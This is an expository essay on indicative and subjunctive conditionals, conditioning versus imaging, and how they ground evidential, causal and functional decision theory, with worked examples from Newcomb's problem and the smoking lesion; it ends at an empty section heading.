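# Indicative and subjunctive conditionals in evidential, causal and functional decision theory

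## Two kinds of "if" and how each is evaluated

A conditional is a sentence that joins two clauses with "if". Logicians call the if-clause the antecedent and the other clause the consequent, and write the whole as "if A, C". English has two main kinds. An indicative conditional, such as "If Mary didn't cook the dinner, Tom did", is about what is the case if its antecedent is true. A subjunctive conditional, or counterfactual, such as "If Mary hadn't cooked the dinner, Tom would have", is about what would be or would have been the case. The difference matters to the theory of rational choice because someone weighing an act asks what happens if they do it. That "if" has one meaning in evidential decision theory, where the rational choice is the act that would be the best news, and another in causal decision theory, where it is the act that would bring about the best results.

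The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Ernest Adams, who in 1970 set two sentences side by side:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) points out that a person can accept the first sentence and reject the second. The fact that somebody shot Kennedy dead in Dallas is enough to support the first, because if the killer wasn't Oswald, it was someone else. Judging the second requires a view about what would have happened that day without Oswald. Unless another gunman stood ready, Kennedy would have survived the motorcade. So we hold Kennedy's death fixed when we evaluate the first sentence, leaving only the killer's identity open, but not when we evaluate the second.

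Both sentences are about the past, but the same difference arises in conditionals about a future choice. Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, imagines a canny investor deciding whether to buy ostrich-farming futures in a market that looks like a bubble. An onlooker can reasonably believe "If he invests, he will make a packet", since his investing would be a sign that the market is sounder than it looks. The same onlooker can also believe "If he were to invest, he would make a loss", since his buying in does nothing to improve the market. Bradley explains that one can suppose something either by treating it as new evidence or by treating it as if an outside intervention had made it true.

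Grammar is only a rough guide to which way of supposing a speaker has in mind. Someone outside a shaky building says, "If you go in, you will get hurt." After the roof falls in, the speaker restates the warning as "If you had gone in, you would have got hurt." Because of examples like this, some philosophers class the "will" sentences with the "would" sentences. The discussion below depends on the way of supposing, whatever the verb.

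Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb, is a choice in which the two ways of supposing give different results. A person faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor, who is right 99% of the time whichever way people choose, has already forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was "opaque box only" and left it empty if the forecast was "both". The indicative "If I take only the opaque box, the million is in it" is 99% likely. The subjunctive "If I were to take only the opaque box, the million would be in it" may have a different probability, because the predictor filled the box or left it empty before the choice began.

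### Conditioning and Adams's thesis

Frank Ramsey described how people evaluate an indicative in 1929. Two people who argue about "If p, will q?" add p hypothetically to what they know and argue about q on that basis. Probability theory has an exact version of this, called conditioning. To condition on A, discard every possibility in which A is false and rescale what remains so that it adds up to 1. The result is the conditional probability of C given A:

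P(C|A) = P(A and C) / P(A), provided P(A) is not 0.

Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that A is false, 40% likely that A and C are both true, and 10% likely that A is true and C is false. Conditioning on A rules out the cases where A is false. In the remaining cases, C is four times as likely as not-C, so P(C|A) is 0.8.

According to Adams's thesis, an indicative "if A, C" is assertable to the degree that P(C|A) is high. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, calls the thesis well established and treats how to explain it as the open question. The main competing account reads "if A, C" as the conditional of the logic textbooks, which is true whenever A is false or C is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a speaker is 90% sure that Sue won't get a job offer and thinks it only 10% likely that she will decline if she gets one. The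 speaker should then find "If they offer it to her, she'll decline" improbable, which fits a P(C|A) of 0.10. The textbook conditional is 91% probable, almost entirely because the offer probably won't come. Someone who accepted the textbook account would have to find nearly every conditional with an unlikely antecedent believable.

Adams's approach also explains why people refuse to make some inferences. For example, they don't infer "if you soak the match in water and strike it, it will light" from "if you strike the match, it will light." The second conditional can be very unlikely even when the first is very likely, because the match is dry in most of the possibilities in which you strike it and can still fail to light in the ones where it is wet.

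Conditioning gives no answer when P(A) is 0, because there is no probability to rescale. This fits how people use indicatives, since someone who knows for certain that Ann is in Paris has no use for a thought beginning "If Ann isn't in Paris". They can still think about what would be happening if Ann had not gone there, but they need another method to do so.

### Closest worlds

In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) started from Ramsey's test and asked when a conditional is true. His answer uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. Among the worlds where A is true, one differs least from the actual world. "If A, C" is true if C is true in that world and false if C is false there.

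Formally, a selection function f takes an antecedent A and a world w and returns a single world f(A, w), the closest A-world to w. Stalnaker put conditions on f. A has to hold at the world it returns. Where A already holds at w, the function returns w itself, since nothing resembles w more than w does. Its choices for different antecedents also have to fit one ordering of worlds by resemblance. (Where A is impossible, f returns an "absurd world" in which everything is true.)

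Stalnaker meant the theory to cover both indicatives and subjunctives. On his later account, they differ in which worlds count as close. For an indicative, the selected world must be one that the speakers have not ruled out. People discussing the assassination take it for granted that somebody killed Kennedy, so the closest world in which Oswald didn't do it is one in which someone else did. A subjunctive lifts that restriction, so the closest world can be one in which Kennedy lives.

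Because f returns exactly one world, and either C or not-C holds there, one of "if A, C" and "if A, not C" must be true whenever A is possible. Stalnaker thought this matched the way people argue. People deny "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" by saying that we would be in it. David Lewis disagreed in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*. If nobody tossed a fair coin, a world where it was tossed and landed heads seems as close to ours as one where it was tossed and landed tails. Lewis allowed such ties and counted a counterfactual as true only if C holds at every closest A-world, so "If it had been tossed, it would have landed heads" and "If it had been tossed, it would have landed tails" are both false.

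Stalnaker replied that when several worlds tie and C holds at only some of them, the conditional is neither true nor false. Calling a conditional false or indeterminate doesn't much help someone who wants to know how much to rely on it. Suppose 90% of the red balls in a bag have a black spot. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that hearing "If I pick a red ball, it will have a black spot" is indeterminate is less helpful than hearing that it is 90% likely, and hearing that it is false would be less helpful still.

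### Keeping the past fixed

The account so far leaves open what makes one world closer than another. Kit Fine showed that closeness can't be everyday resemblance, using the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." Suppose that the button worked and that Nixon never pressed it. A world in which he pressed it but the signal failed in the wire looks much more like ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war does. Judging closeness by everyday resemblance would therefore wrongly make the sentence false.

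Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied that counterfactuals rely on a different kind of similarity, and that the way to find it is to work back from the counterfactuals people accept. He arrived at a ranking:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of the actual laws of nature.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which the world matches ours exactly.
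3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that people care about greatly.

In one possible world of the Nixon example, history runs exactly as it did until just before the crucial moment, when a few extra neurons fire in his brain, he presses the button and the missiles fly. This requires one small miracle and preserves almost the entire past. If the laws are deterministic, avoiding that miracle would require a different past all the way back. A second small miracle could stop the missiles afterwards, but the match with the actual world would be only approximate, because Nixon's fingerprint would still be on the button and the wire would be slightly warm. Removing every such trace would take an enormous miracle. The ranking therefore makes the world with the missiles the closest, and that world has the same past as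 the actual one but a different future.

The default excludes what Lewis called backtracking, which is reading a counterfactual so that a different present implies a different past. In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help after all. Lewis granted that a conversation can make the second line of reasoning correct for a while, and noticed that the phrase "would have to have been" tends to mark it. Without such prompting, people return to the first, holding the quarrel fixed and supposing that Jim somehow overcame his pride. In Newcomb's problem, "If I took only the opaque box, the predictor would have to have foreseen it" has the same form as the argument that there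 would have been no quarrel.

Elga argued in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, from the physics of irreversible processes, that in many ordinary cases the four weights don't deliver a fixed past. I think this damages Lewis's explanation more than the default. Lewis also considered stipulating that the relevant worlds match ours until shortly before the time of the antecedent, and he conceded that this works well in ordinary cases. He wanted something more general because the stipulation can't handle "If kangaroos had no tails", which is about no particular time, and because it rules out backward causation by definition. A decision theorist who only needs the past to stay fixed can accept both limitations.

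### The Oswald pair in numbers

Closeness also gives a second way of supposing something when beliefs come in degrees. Imaging on A moves the probability of each world where A is false to the closest world where A is true, and worlds where A is already true keep their probability. *Imaging Uncertainty* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) repeats an example of Lewis's that contrasts this with conditioning. Three worlds have a probability of 1/3 each. A is true at the first two, and the second is the closest A-world to the third. Conditioning on A preserves the ratios among the A-worlds, so the first two get 1/2 each. Imaging leaves the first with 1/3 and the second with 2/3, because all of the third world's probability moves to the second.

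Suppose someone is certain that somebody killed Kennedy. They are 0.90 confident that Oswald acted alone with no back-up, 0.05 confident that Oswald did it while a back-up shooter stood ready, and 0.05 confident that someone else did it. The antecedent is that Oswald did not kill Kennedy.

| Possibility | Credence at the start | After conditioning | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oswald did it, no back-up | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
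| Oswald did it, back-up ready | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone else did it | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Oswald doesn't do it, the back-up does | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Oswald doesn't do it, Kennedy lives | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| **Probability that someone else kills Kennedy** | | **1** | **0.10** |

Conditioning on the antecedent rules out both possibilities in which Oswald was the shooter. The remaining possibility had probability 0.05, which rescaling raises to 1. The person is therefore certain of the indicative, even though they think its antecedent is very unlikely.

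Imaging moves the probability of each world in which Oswald killed Kennedy to the nearest world in which he didn't, holding the past fixed. This moves 0.90 to a world with no back-up shooter, where Kennedy survives, and 0.05 to a world where a back-up shooter kills him. The worlds in which someone else killed Kennedy keep their probability of 0.05, so the subjunctive gets 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. The two possibilities that gain probability started with none, so conditioning could not have raised them, since it only rescales existing probabilities.

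Half of that 0.10 comes from the case in which Oswald was innocent, which is a little odd because "hadn't killed" usually conveys that he did kill Kennedy. For someone certain of his guilt, the probability of the subjunctive falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%, and the conditional probability is undefined. The figures also depend on the default assumption about the past. Someone who reasons that Oswald would have held his fire only if he had known of a second gunman is backtracking, and will get a much higher number.

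Imaging on a single closest world can give counterintuitive probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a bundle of 100 straws, of which ninety are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. Intuitively, the probability that the straw you pick is under 15 cm if it is over 10 cm is 10%, since only one of the ten longer straws is under 15 cm. But if picking the 11 cm straw is the closest alternative to picking a 10 cm straw, imaging moves the whole 90% to the 11 cm straw and gives 91%. The encyclopedia reaches the same verdict on "If it had been over 10 cm, it would have been under 15 cm." Eva and Hartmann describe a generalised form of imaging that divides a world's probability among several closest worlds. If all ten longer straws count as equally close, each receives a tenth of the 90%, and the answer is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. This result depends on which worlds count as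 closest, which the formula doesn't determine.

### The triviality result

Lewis (1976) proved in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* that, if the antecedent is possible, the probability that a Stalnaker conditional is true equals the probability of its consequent after imaging on its antecedent. The 0.10 above can therefore be read as the probability that the subjunctive is true.

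In 1976 Lewis refuted the thesis that conditioning and the indicative are related in the same way, so that some proposition A → C always has the probability P(C|A). This thesis goes further than a claim about assertability, and *Intervention and the Probabilities of Indicative Conditionals* notes that some philosophers call it Stalnaker's thesis to distinguish it from Adams's. According to Schwarz, in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, Lewis had himself suggested it in an abandoned textbook.

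Suppose that P(A → C) = P(C|A) for every probability function that could represent someone's beliefs. Take a person who gives some probability both to "A and C" and to "A and not C". Learning something by conditioning leads from one reasonable state of belief to another, so the equation must still hold after this person learns C, and also after they learn not-C. That gives two results:

P(A → C | C) = P(C | A and C) = 1

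P(A → C | not C) = P(C | A and not C) = 0

Any proposition's probability is the average of its probability given C and its probability given not-C, weighted by how likely each is. So:

P(A → C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C)

But P(A → C) was supposed to equal P(C|A), so P(C|A) = P(C), and supposing A never makes any difference to the probability of C. That is absurd, since the probability of rolling a six with a fair die is 1/6, but 1/3 given an even number. The equation can hold in general only in belief states too simple to give positive probability to three mutually exclusive possibilities, which is why Lewis called this a triviality result.

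The indicative is therefore hard to treat as an ordinary proposition that people believe to the degree that they think it true. Adams's followers hold that it expresses a judgement about C under the supposition of A, and that it is not itself true or false. Lewis, in a later postscript, agreed with Frank Jackson, who gives the indicative the textbook truth conditions plus a special convention that makes it assertable only when P(C|A) is high. Others let the proposition vary with what the speaker believes. Lewis conceded that his proofs do not rule this out, and *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context* (2014) provides models in which a version of it is consistent. Van Fraassen (2024) examines the proof's other assumption, that conditioning always leads from one reasonable state of belief to another. Evidential decision theory can use P(C|A) whichever of these views is right, because it needs only that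 number to weight the possible outcomes of an act. Causal decision theory weights them by their probability under subjunctive supposition, which is calculated by imaging.

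## How the two conditionals give evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) share most of their arithmetic. Both multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by a probability, add up the products and favour the act with the highest total:

Expected utility of A = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(O, supposing A) × value(O)

They differ in how they suppose the act.

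The probabilities do have to depend on the act somehow. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, gives the example of a student who has a test tomorrow and can study or party tonight. Partying is better than studying if she is going to pass, and also better if she is going to fail. If she gave passing the same probability under both acts, the party would win, even though studying makes her much more likely to pass. EDT takes account of this by conditioning on the act (Σ stands for the sum over all outcomes):

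V(A) = Σ P(O|A) × value(O)

Adams's thesis equates the P(O|A) in this formula with the assertability of the indicative conditional "If I do A, O will happen". Accordingly, Cantwell (2012), in *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory*, uses the probabilities of indicative conditionals as the weights in EDT.

### From Stalnaker's letter to the causal formula

Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, proposed different weights. The letter dates from 21 May 1972 and starts from a technical observation. Take a possible act A, and give every proposition B the probability that "if A, B" has on Stalnaker's theory of conditionals. The resulting numbers obey the laws of probability, so they can serve as weights in an expected utility:

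U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × value(S)

A > S means "If I were to do A, S would be the case", where each S is a possible result of the act. Stalnaker preferred P(A > S) to P(S|A) because an act can be a sign of something good without causing it. He wrote that only an ostrich would count such a sign as a reason to act, since the person would be changing the evidence while knowing that the facts stayed the same.

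Gibbard and Harper (1976) turned the proposal into a full theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a working paper they published in 1978. They began from the thought that someone weighing a major decision reasonably asks, about each act, what would happen if they performed it. The two kinds of expected utility are EDT's V and the causal U.

### Newcomb's problem calculated both ways

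Stalnaker had just come across Newcomb's problem when he wrote the letter. He thought that taking both boxes was the only rational choice, and wanted a version of expected utility that agreed. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and dollars as the measure of value, EDT gives:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

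The predictor needn't be nearly this good. With these prizes, one box comes out ahead under EDT at any accuracy above 50.05%.

For the causal calculation, let q be the person's probability that the opaque box is full. The predictor has already filled it or left it empty, so Gibbard and Harper treat its contents as causally independent of the choice. By their definition, this means that "If I took one box, the million would be there" is true exactly when "If I took both boxes, the million would be there" is true. Both subjunctives therefore have probability q, and CDT gives:

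- One box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1,000,000q
- Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000,000q + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is. By the same reasoning, the student should have gone to the party. The reasoning fails for her because studying affects whether she passes, but according to CDT it works in Newcomb's problem because the choice doesn't affect what is in the box. Defenders of EDT reply that people who accept the argument usually get $1,000, while people who reject it usually get $1,000,000.

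Stalnaker accepted that someone who has just taken both boxes should bet that the million isn't there, and that if they had taken one box, they should have bet that it was. So he kept conditioning as the rule for revising beliefs, and therefore for betting, but rejected it as the rule for evaluating acts. In his view the two-boxer has nothing to regret, because choosing differently would have changed the fair odds on the million but not what was in the box.

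### Ties and dependency hypotheses

Stalnaker's formula needs each act to have one definite outcome that would follow from it. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows what goes wrong otherwise, using a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. If you take the bet, you will lose either $99 or $100. But if the closest worlds can tie, as Lewis held, "If I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "If I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. Both get probability 0, so the formula values the bet at 0, no worse than refusing it. Cantwell points out that "I would lose $99 or $100" is still true, so the value of an act would depend on how finely we divide its outcomes.

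Lewis repaired the formula in 1981 with what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a complete account of how the things that the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what the agent does now. The agent weights each hypothesis by its probability before the act:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × value(A and K)

Newcomb's problem has two dependency hypotheses. Either the million is there whatever I do, or it is missing whatever I do. Their probabilities are q and 1 − q, which gives the same totals as before. The coin bet needs only one hypothesis, that taking the bet would produce a 50% chance of each loss. The bet is then worth −$99.50, as it should be.

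Lewis's version still assumes that each act would produce one definite set of chances, and he admitted to misgivings about this. James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, asks you to imagine having one more child than you ever actually have, and to say what the chance is that she would become a dentist. He thinks the facts don't settle this. He and Jordan Howard Sobel therefore formulated CDT with the generalised form of imaging. Gallow proves that these versions agree with Gibbard and Harper's when each act has a definite outcome and the outcomes cover everything the agent cares about, so the choice between them makes no difference in Newcomb's problem.

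### Smoking and the tickle defence

An act can cause an outcome or merely be a sign of it. Stalnaker's letter describes a man deciding whether to smoke who finds two explanations of the link with cancer equally likely. Either smoking causes cancer, or a genetic tendency to cancer accompanies a nervous disposition that inclines people to smoke. Stalnaker gave no figures, but suppose that 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer. Conditioning makes the man's risk 20 percentage points higher if he smokes than if he doesn't. Under causal supposition, smoking would add 20 points if it causes cancer and nothing if the genes explain the whole gap, so the average increase is 10 points.

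This can change what he should do. Suppose he values cancer at −100 and the pleasure of smoking at +15. He starts out 50% confident that he will smoke, which puts his overall risk of cancer at 20%.

| | Risk under EDT | Expected utility under EDT | Risk under CDT | Expected utility under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 30% | −15 | 25% | −10 |
| Don't smoke | 10% | −10 | 15% | −15 |

Each causal figure is the average of his risk under the two explanations. If the genes are responsible, his risk is 20% whatever he does. The causal figures are therefore 25% if he smokes (the average of 30% and 20%) and 15% if he abstains (the average of 10% and 20%). EDT favours abstaining, and CDT favours smoking.

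In the pure case, often called the smoking lesion, a genetic condition that promotes both smoking and lung cancer explains the entire correlation between them. Stern calls this case "Big Tobacco's Dream". Under CDT, smoking then adds nothing to the risk, so anyone who enjoys it should smoke. Under EDT, the 20 points still seem to count against smoking. This looks like a mistake, much like avoiding a therapist because people who see therapists tend to be anxious, which is Fusco's example.

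In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells developed a reply on behalf of EDT called the tickle defence. The gene has to influence the choice through something, most plausibly a craving, or "tickle", that the person can feel. Suppose that 35% of people with the craving and 5% of people without it get cancer, whether or not they smoke. If five-sixths of smokers and one-sixth of non-smokers have the craving, the overall cancer rates are again 30% for smokers and 10% for non-smokers. But someone who feels the craving knows about it before choosing, and their risk is 35% either way. Smoking therefore gives them no further evidence that they will get cancer, so EDT allows it too.

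Eells's version of the tickle defence assumes that people know their own beliefs and desires, and that the common cause affects their choice only through these. It doesn't require a literal tickle. Either assumption can fail. Stalnaker stipulated that the man has no independent way to find out whether he has the nervous disposition, and a gene might also affect how people get from their desires to a decision. The defence is even weaker against a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is 99% accurate among people with the same known beliefs and desires. It reduces the number of realistic cases where EDT and CDT disagree, but the two ways of supposing an act remain different.

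### Indicatives as advice

The contrast between the Oswald sentences is much harder to notice in sentences about the future, which complicates the seemingly neat match between the theories and the two conditionals. Before the assassination, "If Oswald doesn't kill Kennedy, someone else will" would have expressed much the same claim as "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" did afterwards. Cantwell explains this by saying that several futures were open before the shooting, and that afterwards only the subjunctive could be used to talk about the ones that had closed.

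Morton (2004), in *Indicative versus subjunctive in future conditionals*, shows that people can think in either the indicative or the subjunctive way even when the wording doesn't mark the difference. Observers watch an agent, Lara, approach a bomb that is probably live. Live bombs carry orange paint, which she can see and they can't. The observers can say, "If Lara touches it, it will explode," when they think about the bomb and suppose that she touches it while leaving the bomb as it is. They can also say, "If Lara touches it, it will not explode," when they think about Lara, who would never touch a live bomb, and treat the touch as evidence that the bomb is a dud.

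Keith DeRose argued in 2010 that the conditionals people use in deliberation are indicatives, including those with "were". *DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation*, a critical discussion, repeats some of DeRose's evidence, which is that it sounds contradictory to say that Eve will sin if I put her in a certain situation but wouldn't sin if I were to put her in it. DeRose (2012) clarified that the form with "were" differs in literal content from the form without it, in ways that matter to its use in deliberation.

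The trouble with this view is that a well-supported indicative can be bad advice. In Allan Gibbard's example, Sly Pete is playing poker against Mr Stone. Zack has secretly signalled Stone's hand to Pete, so Zack knows that Pete will call only with better cards and can say, "If Pete calls, he will win." Jack has seen both hands and knows that Pete's is worse, so he can say, "If Pete calls, he will lose." Both have good grounds for what they say, but only Jack's conditional should guide Pete while he is deciding whether to call.

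DeRose answers that an indicative is useless for deliberation when it rests on backtracking grounds. Zack supposes that Pete calls, reasons back to the good cards that would explain the call, and then reasons forward to a win. Jack only reasons forward. On this account, a speaker who puts "were" into a conditional signals that they aren't relying on reasoning like Zack's.

Krzyżanowska (2020), in *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals*, agrees that indicatives can guide choices but rejects the backtracking test. "If Malcolm wants a well-paid job, he should study law" can be good advice even though the speaker reasons back from the job to the degree. "If Felix wears that jacket, he will be able to wear just about anything" is bad advice for someone trying to build his confidence, although Krzyżanowska finds no backtracking in it. Neither example is decisive against the test. DeRose objects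 to reasoning that revises one's view of what has already happened, and planning a career backwards doesn't require that. Wearing the jacket seems to be evidence of confidence that Felix already has, so the reasoning behind that conditional looks rather like Zack's.

Krzyżanowska holds that a conditional expresses an inference from its antecedent to its consequent, which needn't be causal. "If you get a golden retriever, it will be a friendly dog" is useful even though buying the dog doesn't make it friendly. A causal decision theorist can accept this example, because the choice of breed still affects what sort of dog the buyer gets. *DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation* explains the poker case differently. Zack's conditional is acceptable only as long as Pete decides by looking at the cards. If Pete called because he had heard it, he would remove the grounds for believing it. Jack's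 conditional stays true however Pete makes up his mind.

On all these answers, Zack's indicative is unfit for Pete to use, even though it has a high conditional probability. If DeRose is right, people deliberate with indicative conditionals but choose which ones to use in a way that mostly follows CDT.

### Subjunctives that favour one box

Using subjunctives doesn't guarantee CDT's result either. Gallow imagines someone who took both boxes from a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. It can sound true to many people that, had this person taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would have been there. It can also sound true to them that the predictor would still have expected two boxes and the opaque box would have been empty. If the agent uses the first, backtracking reading with the 99% predictor, P(one box > million) is 0.99, and Gibbard and Harper's formula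 gives EDT's figures of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. CDT's verdict comes from the default rule that keeps the past fixed.

Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the description of the problem supports the reading that favours taking one box. If the predictor is reliable, Dorst reasons, the prediction should also be right in nearly all the close worlds where the person chooses differently. The closest world where they take one box is then one where the predictor expected it. This follows only if the predictor's reliability counts towards how close a world is. On Lewis's ranking, the closest such world shares our past until shortly before the choice, so the prediction is the same and turns out to be wrong.

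Dorst also gives an example without predictors. If I went to the zoo today, it would have been true a year ago that I was a year away from going. That fact about last year depends counterfactually on my choice, but my choice doesn't cause anything to happen last year. Lewis's theory excludes such cases by requiring the relevant states to be distinct from the act, and "I was a year away from going" partly describes the act.

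*Two-boxing is irrational* gives the causal theorist a simpler reply. English speakers sometimes backtrack, but Gibbard and Harper can stipulate a non-backtracking conditional. Ordinary usage then no longer supports their choice of conditional, so they need a separate argument that deliberation should keep the past fixed. They have one, since a choice can't affect what the predictor has already done. Cantwell prefers to formulate CDT with indicatives about the open future, because nobody says "If the future is such-and-such, the past is different from the actual past." This formulation would reverse the usual pairing of theories and conditionals.

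Even when backtracking is out of the way, it matters when the agent assesses the subjunctive. In a case that Fusco takes from Andy Egan, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator. A brain lesion that she may have causes both murderous impulses and bad aim. She is now fairly confident that she would hit him, but if she shot, she would have evidence of the lesion and would expect to miss. Egan thinks she shouldn't shoot, and that she should therefore use the probability of "If I shot, I would hit" given that she shoots. Fusco shows, building on a proof by Gibbard and Harper, that this reintroduces EDT. Since a world where A is true is its own closest A-world, A > S is true there exactly when S is. It follows that:

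P(A > S | A) = P((A > S) and A) / P(A) = P(S and A) / P(A) = P(S|A)

Egan agrees with CDT that people should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but his proposal, read this way, favours taking only one. CDT differs from EDT only if it uses the subjunctive's probability before the agent learns which act they perform.

### Counterfactual or causal decision theory

Brian Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) argues that a theory based on what would happen is different from CDT, and better. Gallow replies that this theory is the most popular version of CDT, and notes that Hedden's preferred formula is the one Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper used.

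In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other aside and break the window instead, but throwing takes some effort. Your throw would cause the window to break, even though the window will break whether or not you throw. Hedden takes this to count against evaluating acts by the good results they cause. Gallow answers that CDT is about influence, meaning which things vary with your choice, and that you have no influence over whether the window breaks. Hedden accepts that, on every existing version of CDT, you should not throw.

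Hedden also objects that if you enjoy walking for its own sake, a causal theory will leave this enjoyment out, because a walk doesn't cause itself. Gallow shows that Lewis's formula includes the enjoyment, because it uses the value of the act and the dependency hypothesis together. If a walk and cake at dinner are each worth 2, and nothing you do affects the 50% chance of cake, then walking is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and staying at home is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

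Determinism raises a harder problem. Let Q be the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you take bet A. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic, and you must take one of two bets:

| | Q true | Q false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | +$1 | −$10 |
| Bet B | +$10 | −$1 |

B looks $9 better in both columns, but you can't win B, because if you take it, Q is false. Hedden argues that Lewis has to treat Q as a dependency hypothesis, since no one can control the initial state or the laws. Gallow replies that a dependency hypothesis must be compatible with every available act, and Q isn't compatible with taking B.

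The verdict then depends on how the agent supposes a different act in a deterministic world. Some philosophers suppose a slightly different microscopic state at the beginning of the universe. On that view, taking A would make Q true and win $1, while taking B would lose $1, so A is better. Lewis supposed a small miracle just before the choice. On his view, someone who is going to take B would have lost $10 by taking A, because the miracle means that the laws no longer entail the choice. A is then the better bet only for someone at least 82% confident that they will take it. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson, 2020) defends the counterfactual model of deliberation against deterministic cases like this one, but concludes that the model must distinguish counterfactuals that are relevant to a choice from ones that aren't.

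## Functional decision theory and subjunctive dependence

Causal decision theorists disagree about which counterfactuals a person should use when choosing, but they compare what would happen if the person performed each act. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, meaning a fixed rule that takes a person's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the person compares what would happen if the function returned each act, both in their own head and wherever else something runs or models that function.

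Yudkowsky and Soares start from the distinction that Adams drew with the Oswald sentences. They cite his 1970 paper and write that "conditionals are not counterfactuals", using "conditionals" for the results of conditioning. In their example, an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she took the $1, we should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 with nothing else about the situation changed, she would have been $99 poorer. Under both CDT and FDT, that loss should guide her choice.

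### Calculators, scribes and predictors

Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure the other does too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviours "subjunctively depend" on that function. The calculators needn't share a history, since those of aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently would also display 7336.

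Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, so she would have written something different if it had displayed something different. Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are independent, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

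Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's predictor resembles the distant calculator. She predicts the agent's choice by modelling how the agent decides, so the model and the agent give the same answer unless she has made a mistake. A lesion that causes both smoking and cancer contains no such model. FDT therefore recommends both taking one box and smoking, whereas each standard theory recommends only one of the two.

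### The three formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares use computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator to suppose an act without treating it as evidence. The operator works on a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. The operation do(X = x) sets X to x, erases the arrows leading into X, and recalculates everything downstream of X. All other variables keep their probabilities.

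In a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction, which determines what is in the opaque box. Conditioning on "she takes one box" makes a one-boxing predisposition more likely, and therefore a full box more likely. The operation do(act = one box) erases the arrow from the predisposition to the act, so the probability of a full box doesn't change. Imaging with the past held fixed also leaves this probability unchanged.

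Let x be what the agent has observed, a an available act, and E(V | …) the expected value of the outcome given whatever follows the bar. Each theory recommends the act a that makes its formula largest:

- EDT: E(V | observation = x, act = a)
- CDT: E(V | observation = x, do(act = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(x) = a))

FDT(x) stands for the output of the agent's decision function when she has observed x. FDT needs a graph with extra nodes for the outputs of functions and arrows for subjunctive dependence as well as ordinary causation. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision function's output to both the agent's act and the prediction.

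EDT and CDT condition on the observation x, whereas FDT keeps the possibilities in which the agent saw something else and uses x to pick out which output to intervene on.

The philosopher William MacAskill worries that this means ignoring evidence. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that they prefer hummus. If FDT evaluates choices by the original probabilities, it seems to recommend avocado. Abram Demski, a defender of this family of theories, answers in the comments that the agent chooses an output for each state of information separately. Ordering avocado after finding that one prefers hummus is a bad rule even by the original probabilities.

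### How to suppose, and what to suppose

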